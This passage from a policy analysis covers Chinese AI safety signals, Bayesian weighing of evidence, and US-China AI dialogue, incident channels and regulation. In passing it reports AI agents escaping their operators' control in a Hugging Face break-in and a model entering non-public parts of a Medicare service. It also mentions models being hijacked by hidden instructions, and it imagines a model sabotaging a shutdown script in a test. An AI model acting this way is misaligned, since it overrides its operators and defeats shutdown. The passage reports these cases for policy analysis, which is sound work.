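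This last reading fits the evidence best, except that Chinese authorities settled their position on political content years ago and are undecided only about the other dangers. A possible explanation is Sheehan's account of how Beijing handled the internet in three stages, "control, harness, govern". The authorities first bring speech under control, then spread the technology through the economy, and only then deal with its wider social effects. He thinks AI is just entering the third stage, with the rules on AI companions as an early example. Gewirtz recalls that the state largely left internet companies alone as long as they censored, until it decided that they posed financial and social risks and cracked down on the whole sector. If AI follows the same course, a long period of little action on dangerous abilities would be a poor guide to how the state would respond to a serious accident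 in China.

### "Fearmongering" and the Framework on the same day

On 14 September 2026, at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, TC260 released version 3.0 of the Framework, which includes warnings about loss of control. The same day, according to English-language reports, the foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow AI development as "fearmongering". A reader of both might conclude that one part of the Chinese government feared AI while another mocked that fear.

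The exchange at the ministry's briefing covered less than the headlines suggested. Over the weekend, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called on companies to slow down. Amodei had also argued that the United States should slow China's progress, including by keeping its controls on advanced chips, although he wrote that setting a global pace "will require cooperation with China", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported. The question to the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, combined the call for a slowdown with the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could threaten American security.

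Guo replied in Chinese that "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各種威脅敘事), confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) translated the first phrase as "fear-mongering". In English, that sounds like criticism of people who are afraid of AI. The Chinese phrase could equally mean stories about the threat from China, which was half of what the reporter had asked about. Guo did not say that AI was safe or that a slowdown was unnecessary. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story from that day, presented his remark as a reply to the part of the question about China.

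Each reading can account for the two events:

- If the concern is sincere, Guo was rejecting containment and TC260 was addressing the danger. A day later Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.
- If safety talk is diplomacy, both moves served the same end. Guo refused American terms, while the Framework presented China as a responsible power with rules of its own. Thorbecke thinks that the English version was "clearly aimed for Western audiences".
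- If safety means political control, the Party was refusing foreign limits on a source of national strength while demanding that the technology obey at home.
- If the state is divided, the foreign ministry and the CAC were each doing their own job, possibly without consulting each other.

The timing is weaker evidence for the diplomatic explanation than it looks. TC260 must have prepared the Framework long before Amodei published his essay, so nobody can have planned the coincidence. The divided-state explanation is also somewhat less convincing, because the Chinese text leaves much less of a contradiction to explain. But the day's events would be unsurprising under any of the four readings, so they give little reason to prefer one over another.

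### How much should a signal change one's mind?

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing would require developers to test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model. All the numbers here are invented. A Chinese leader then gives a speech about keeping AI under human control. The analyst judges that such a speech would be 90 percent likely if Beijing would require the tests and 80 percent likely if it would not, since leaders like to sound responsible in either case. The new belief is:

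(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 33 percent

Next, the CAC issues a binding rule that companies must report any evidence that their models can help make biological weapons, with fines for hiding it. The rule does not require tests before release, so it does not settle whether Beijing is willing to require them. The analyst thinks such a rule would be 40 percent likely if Beijing were willing and only 5 percent likely if it were not, because a government with no interest in the danger would be unlikely to burden its own companies this way.

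| Evidence | Likelihood if Beijing would require tests | Likelihood if it would not | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 30% |
| Speech | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Binding rule | 40% | 5% | 8 | 79% |

The rule more than doubles the probability that the government is sincere, while the speech hardly changes it. A sincere government was more likely to give the speech than to issue the rule, but the speech is weak evidence because an insincere government would probably give it too.

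If no rule appears in the period when the analyst expected one, the same arithmetic lowers the belief from 33 percent to about 23 percent. The drop is modest because even a willing government had a 60 percent chance of not issuing that particular rule.

A policy that burdens companies is not necessarily good evidence of what a government believes about AI risk. The export controls of October 2026 impose paperwork on Chinese companies, but a government that cared only about protecting its technology would probably impose them too, so they are little evidence of concern about the risk. Dismissive remarks can be as easy to make as solemn ones. Xu chairs a company that sells AI chips and would profit if Chinese laboratories sped up, so his comment about feeling the risks deserves no more weight than a minister's speech about human control.

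### Why ten documents may count as one

Suppose the analyst starts again at 30 percent and finds ten Chinese documents that warn about dangerous abilities. Each would be 60 percent likely if Beijing would require tests and 40 percent likely if it would not, a ratio of 1.5. If ten unconnected groups had written them, the analyst could multiply the ten ratios to get about 58, which would raise the belief to 96 percent.

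The calculation is badly wrong if a single group wrote all ten documents. The first document shows what the group thinks, so the other nine are to be expected whatever Beijing intends to do. Each of those nine has a ratio of about one, and the belief rises only to 39 percent. The number of independent groups matters much more than the number of documents, and with three groups behind the ten documents the belief would reach 59 percent.

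These sources are only partly independent of one another. Most signatories of the AI Safety Commitments also had input into the generative AI standard, so the two documents partly reflect the views of the same companies. The overlap extends to foreign analysis. China Media Project found that two scientists who contributed to the standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan.

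Tsinghua CISS's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) collects six essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. They all come from a single project, which the centre organised after discussing the subject in Munich with the Brookings Institution (an American think tank) and a Swiss mediation group. Counting the essays separately would treat one Chinese conversation, partly prompted by foreigners, as six.

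Repetition is still informative, because a group that keeps publishing the same warning for three years has at least not been told to stop. Changes between versions of a text, as with the Framework, also provide new information.

### Two opposite mistakes

Clark's remark that China cares about "the same" risks may be mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the other side reasons as one does oneself, because the two sides can use the same term for different threats. To many American safety researchers, an AI-enabled cyberattack suggests criminals with a downloaded model or an agent that has escaped its operators, while Chinese officials often have the US government in mind. When a reporter asked in March 2026 about a Pentagon plan to use AI tools to find weaknesses in China's power grids, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that the United States had "long been the leading source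 of instability in cyberspace", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

Sheehan told ChinaTalk he had a "half-baked" theory of why Chinese officials worry less than Americans about AI being used to make biological weapons. He suggested that Americans see their country as a target for the world's terrorists, so they quickly imagine one using AI to make a pathogen, while Chinese officials think of terrorists as domestic and are less worried about foreign groups. Gewirtz and Schneider both called it a bad take. Gewirtz said he could think of no regime more given to planning for catastrophe than Xi's, and attributed the lack of concern to assumptions about how much AI adds to what people can already do. Sheehan replied that the regime's paranoia was real but mostly about the United States.

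A convincing demonstration that AI helps a novice make a weapon could change minds in Beijing fairly quickly if Gewirtz is right, but it might be less persuasive than Americans expect if Sheehan is right.

The Tsinghua collection partly supports Gewirtz. In it, Xiao Qian describes biological and chemical misuse as unlikely but extremely severe, and cyberattacks and disinformation as the near-term dangers. She recommends testing open-weight models for misuse before release and delaying the release of their weights where safety research is not ready. But the experiments she relies on are American, including one by the RAND Corporation in which three models gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Chinese diplomats have sometimes had other priorities. At a 2025 meeting of the OPCW, the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, China's delegation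 promoted a training course for 39 people from 28 countries and argued that a few countries must not monopolise AI (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9"新兴技术"下所作发言*).

Mirror-imaging can also make concern look like indifference. American laboratories test for dangerous abilities voluntarily, so an American may take the lack of such testing at a Chinese company as carelessness. Sheehan suggests that Chinese companies already have heavy compliance duties and so do not add voluntary tests, whereas American companies historically had few duties and put their effort into voluntary work. Searching for American terms can also miss relevant Chinese work. According to Thorbecke, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

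An official can also believe that a danger is real and still be calm about it. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, wrote that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. People who trust the state to shut down a dangerous system may think catastrophe much less likely than a San Francisco engineer would, even if they agree on what an uncontrolled model might do.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss every Chinese statement as propaganda. An analyst who does this assigns every statement a likelihood ratio of one before reading it, so nothing Beijing says could change the analyst's mind. The analyst also ignores useful admissions, such as Wang Zhiwei's that China urgently needs better testing. Even a statement made for show can have effects, because an official in Beijing who wants stricter rules can quote Xi's words about human control to a colleague who does not.

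Blanket suspicion is also rarely applied consistently. An analyst may discount Xi's speech as theatre but take "fearmongering" at face value, although both could be propaganda. Some Chinese developers make the same mistake in reverse. According to Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, they dismiss American alarm about AI as hypocrisy and treat loss of control as a purely American problem. They have some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei's essay called for both a slowdown and holding China back, but a warning that serves the interests of the person giving it can still be true.

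## Which US decisions depend on this

American officials have to decide whether to negotiate and with whom, what to ask for, how to regulate their own companies, and how to treat Chinese standards and models. Each decision depends on a different part of the evidence, and none requires a complete theory of what Chinese leaders believe. Domestic regulation depends on China much less than many people in that debate assume.

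### Whether to talk, and with whom

The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. Singer and colleagues write that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Yet Sheehan's list of the Chinese delegation includes agencies that deal with AI, namely the CAC, the MIIT, the NDRC and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, however.

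The two governments agreed to resume talks at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Since then they have described each result differently.

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel |
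| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must remain under human control |

Lawder (2026) reported the May protocol in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, based on an interview with Bessent, who expected talks on it within four to eight weeks. The first round of dialogue took place about four months later, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

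After Xi's state visit that month, the White House announced the incident channel and promised another exchange by November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government kept "AI" in its English text, which is quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

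On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Reuters reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met for an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced a different result, that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks, but it does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the channel.

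Bessent's wording also varied within a single interview, from "any military decisions" at first to launching a "major military operation" later. A system that chose its own targets after a general had approved the operation would comply with the second version but arguably violate the first. Either version would go well beyond the November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had suggested using that earlier agreement as the basis for a dialogue on military AI. Until a Chinese official confirms the wording, it is safer to treat the agreement Bessent described as his account of a conversation.

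It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced a separate date for it as of 17 November, and a week later Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. It is also unclear who will staff the incident channel and whether the channel is working yet.

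Holding the AI talks alongside the trade negotiations gives them a powerful Chinese sponsor. Bessent's usual counterpart is He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member who used to run the NDRC and whose protégé runs it now. Partly for that reason, Sheehan considers the NDRC a logical leader for the Chinese delegation. But the arrangement also ties the AI talks to the tariff dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks may collapse too.

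The CAC comes closest to combining authority with technical staff. It has a direct line to Xi's chief of staff and can call on testers and standards writers at CNCERT and TC260. But as far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience discussing technical matters with foreign officials. He would have it lead a working group on testing rather than the whole delegation. He would turn to the Ministry of Science and Technology to discuss where the science is heading.

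*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for both delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. Open sources can provide names. An American negotiator who wanted a Chinese tester at the talks could ask for Zhang Zhen of CNCERT or Wei Kai of CAICT, both vice-chairs of TC260's working group on AI, and would learn something even if Beijing refused.

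None of this requires the two governments to trust each other. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) says Brookings' long-running unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua has lasted because of mutual interest, not mutual trust. Washington should therefore start with dangers that Chinese institutions already worry about. Cyberattack is the best candidate, although Chinese officials often have the United States in mind as the attacker.

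### What to ask for

American negotiators could ask for at least four things, and some would require much more from Chinese institutions than others.

| Request | Matching definitions? | Capable Chinese tester? | Could Washington check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Yes, of an "incident" | Helpful for explaining what happened | Partly, when a missed incident becomes public |
| Shared test methods | Yes, of success and failure | Yes | Yes, on models anyone can download |
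| Common terms | They are the result | No | Yes, in later Chinese documents |
| Limits on development | Yes, very exact ones | Yes, with access to unreleased models | Hardly at all at present |

**Incident alerts** are the furthest advanced, and analysts had been proposing them for years. Lawfare published a case for an AI hotline in June 2024. The most detailed design comes from Elmgren and Koh at IAPS, the think tank behind the 2024 survey of Chinese testing bodies. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* explains why existing lines would be inadequate. The defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

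Elmgren and Koh would keep the new channel voluntary and run by civilians, and have both sides use it routinely so that it works in an emergency. One option would pair the State Department and CAISI with China's Foreign Ministry and the CAC. The channel would not handle attacks that one government attributes to the other. They think China is least likely to demand concessions for joining if both governments see roughly equal benefits. They also find some signs of Chinese interest, such as China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

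Deciding when to call is harder. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which requires an urgent, large-scale response. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably would not qualify, although it is one of the clearest public cases of AI agents escaping their operators' control. A second OpenAI case almost certainly would not qualify either. During an internal exercise in June, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed records tied to individual patients.

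Neither case fits neatly into TC260's guide to AI incidents either. Each government could follow its own definition and still never warn the other about the events that most resemble loss of control. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed alerts before the September summit for incidents that count as national security threats. That wording would let each side decide what counts. A lower threshold would bring more warnings, but each warning would reveal a weakness in the sender's laboratories, so both governments would have a reason not to send them.

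A government also cannot report incidents it does not know about. The Chinese filing procedure misses models kept for internal use, so if Beijing reports nothing, it might be unaware of an incident rather than acting in bad faith. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements and may have similar gaps. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would start building the channel anyway, since waiting for better systems could take too long. They are probably right, provided that nobody treats a lack of reports as evidence that no incidents have occurred.

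With **shared test methods**, each side would learn more about the other's abilities. CAISI and a Chinese institute could run the same cyber test on the same downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 and compare scores. Neither would have to share a secret model, which would address some Chinese experts' worry that joint testing would be a cover for spying. If the scores differed, the testers would have to explain why, and their explanations would show how capable the Chinese institute was. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

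The request for **common terms** matters because the September announcements show that even the name of the subject is unsettled. The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but specialists usually reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability. An official who understood it that way might conclude that the incident channel did not cover today's models. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an agreement on *anquan* was about safety, security or both.

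**Limits on development** would need the most evidence, but the least is available for them. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that it is much harder to count algorithms, or work out everything an algorithm can do, than to count missiles. China has no known tester with the right to examine unreleased models. The White House has also ruled out anything resembling an international regulator. Stan reports that its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

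In an opinion article for Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This could be a workable compromise, since each government would impose the requirements under its own law and outsiders could read the rules even if they could not watch every test.

### The race argument at home

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that rules would slow American companies while China refused to restrain its own, so the United States would lose its lead without making anyone safer. Trump has made versions of this argument. Berkowitz writes that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi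 called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The claim about China is partly right. China does regulate AI. Its companies must file their chatbots with the CAC and keep virtual partners away from minors. But Chinese regulators do not require developers to test for dangerous abilities, and they have let companies publish the weights of models that can carry out cyberattacks. The race argument is about restraint on the most capable models, and the public record supports it on that point, unless officials have been slowing releases by private request.

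People who want more American rules have stretched the evidence in the other direction. When Schumer called China's efforts a wake-up call in 2023, China's binding rules were mostly about content. MIRI's memo relies heavily on statements made to foreigners, which show that some influential people in China are worried but not that a Chinese laboratory has given up a capability it could have had.

The right American policy also often doesn't depend on what Beijing does, though both sides tend to assume it does. A rule that made American laboratories isolate their agents properly would have helped Hugging Face whatever the CAC required in China. Sheehan expects the most important steps on AI safety to be domestic, and doubts that either country will act only because the other has promised to. Washington has already taken one such step. According to Elmgren and Koh, Anthropic's limited release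 of Mythos prompted a shift that led to an executive order strengthening government oversight of frontier models. The Trump administration did this while competing with China, so the race argument is evidently compatible with some rules.

How far regulation would set the US back in its AI race with China depends on the kind of regulation. CAISI's 2026 estimates put leading Chinese models six to eight months behind American ones. If a law added 30 days of testing before every American release, and companies kept training their next models in the meantime, a six-month lead would shrink to five. The delay would not grow with each release. A cap on training would reduce the lead far more, because each month lost would delay every later model.

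Bessent offered a better version of the argument in November, when he said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Stronger American models can help defenders find and repair flaws. But attackers can keep using models they have already downloaded, and a lead protects a hospital only if its security staff can use the better model. The argument supports getting strong defensive tools to the people who need them, but it is a much weaker reason to skip tests before release.

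### Standards, models and chips

The contest over technical standards depends very little on whether Chinese officials are sincere. To take part in the international bodies that write standards, as Wong and Fedasiuk want, Washington needs to know who is drafting what and when it is due. Open sources show both fairly reliably. For example, the ITU's report on testing agents is due in December 2027, so American delegates have about a year to comment on it. American companies with seats in TC260's working group could follow China's own mandatory agent standard from inside the group.

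The Trump administration has made it harder for itself to influence international AI standards. Stan reports that it asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The administration could hold that view and still send engineers to standards meetings, but if it stays away on principle, Chinese draft standards will face less competition.

Some members of Congress want to restrict which AI models federal agencies can use based on where the models come from. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would bar agencies from using AI made by companies in China and other adversary countries, with some exceptions such as research and testing. A rule like this is easy to understand and doesn't require each agency to make a technical judgment. It is harder to apply to an American product built on a Chinese open-weight model,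 because the agency may not know which model the product uses unless the seller has to disclose it.

A private company has to ask more detailed questions about how it will run a model and what it will use it for. If it uses a Chinese developer's own online service, its data goes to that developer. If it downloads the weights, the data can stay on its own servers, and CAISI's tests are a good guide to how the model will behave. A model that hidden instructions can easily hijack may be tolerable for summarising public documents but a terrible choice for an agent with access to payroll. The buyer can learn almost nothing about this risk from a successful CAC filing.

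US chip controls depend more on China's AI capabilities than on its attitude to safety. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

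However, evidence about safety would matter a great deal if Washington considered easing the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer and colleagues think Washington should reject any such "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. The institutional evidence supports them, since no known Chinese tester could check whether companies were keeping the commitments. Washington also could not take back chips it had delivered.

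### Objections to relying on public evidence

A standard that companies use to get their chatbots approved has to set out what they must do. If it were written only to impress Washington, it would also mislead Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chinese authorities can write documents to impress foreigners, and some of CnAISDA's English-language output looks like an example, but that concern applies more to speeches and non-binding frameworks.

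A more serious weakness is that both the research and the policy proposals depend on a few people. Karson Elmgren co-wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, the design for the incident channel, and a plan for a standing dialogue. This work is careful, but Congress would be unwise to count it as several independent opinions. Officials could reduce the problem by commissioning work from people outside this group, especially on companies and security agencies that rarely meet foreign researchers.

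Some findings also arrive too late, such as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which could not have helped anyone prepare for the model's release. Timing is much less of a problem with standards, because drafting usually takes long enough for foreign readers to respond.

Secret intelligence is better than public sources for some questions, such as what officials privately tell companies, but its findings are awkward to use. A negotiator cannot show them to a Chinese counterpart, an engineer at a standards meeting may lack the clearance to read them, and voters cannot check them. It makes sense to start with public sources and save secret collection for the gaps.

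Some former officials think that talking to the Chinese government is a way to collect information. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that talks were "how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She has a point, but hearing an official repeat the Framework adds little to reading it. US officials would learn more from whom Beijing sends, whether those people can answer an unexpected technical question, and whether they can act on what they hear. The 2024 talks in Geneva were useful in this way because they showed who was leading for China, even though the negotiation itself was disappointing.

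Chu also said that without talks the United States would struggle to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who suspects that safety talks are a cover for spying could cite this remark as evidence.

### Who would do the monitoring

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes making part of this work permanent. Officials would agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks and domestic rules, set up alert procedures, and review incidents afterwards. The plan's structure comes from an agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would sit in subgroups, and the two governments would phase in the system.

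Elmgren and Koh suggest a US office for the incident channel, modelled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. They say the channel itself would cost little. Staffing it would cost more, because someone must be able to judge at any hour whether a Chinese message describes a serious danger.

A dialogue provides only what the other government chooses to share, so it cannot replace independent reading. The 2021 House bill would have spent $80 million a year on a public translation centre, but that centre would have covered several countries and every kind of subject. A unit that followed only Chinese AI rules, standards and institutions would presumably need a small fraction of that amount. Congress is not known to have created either that centre or the broader one that Hannas proposed. Remler's 72-hour deadline for CAISI would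 apply to models, not documents.

These proposals would be more useful if one office could connect them. If TC260 published a draft test of whether an agent obeys a shutdown command, a translator could post a translation within days, and CAISI could run the test on a Chinese open-weight model and an American one. At the next round of talks, an American engineer could ask the drafters why a model that sabotaged the shutdown script in one run out of ten had still passed.
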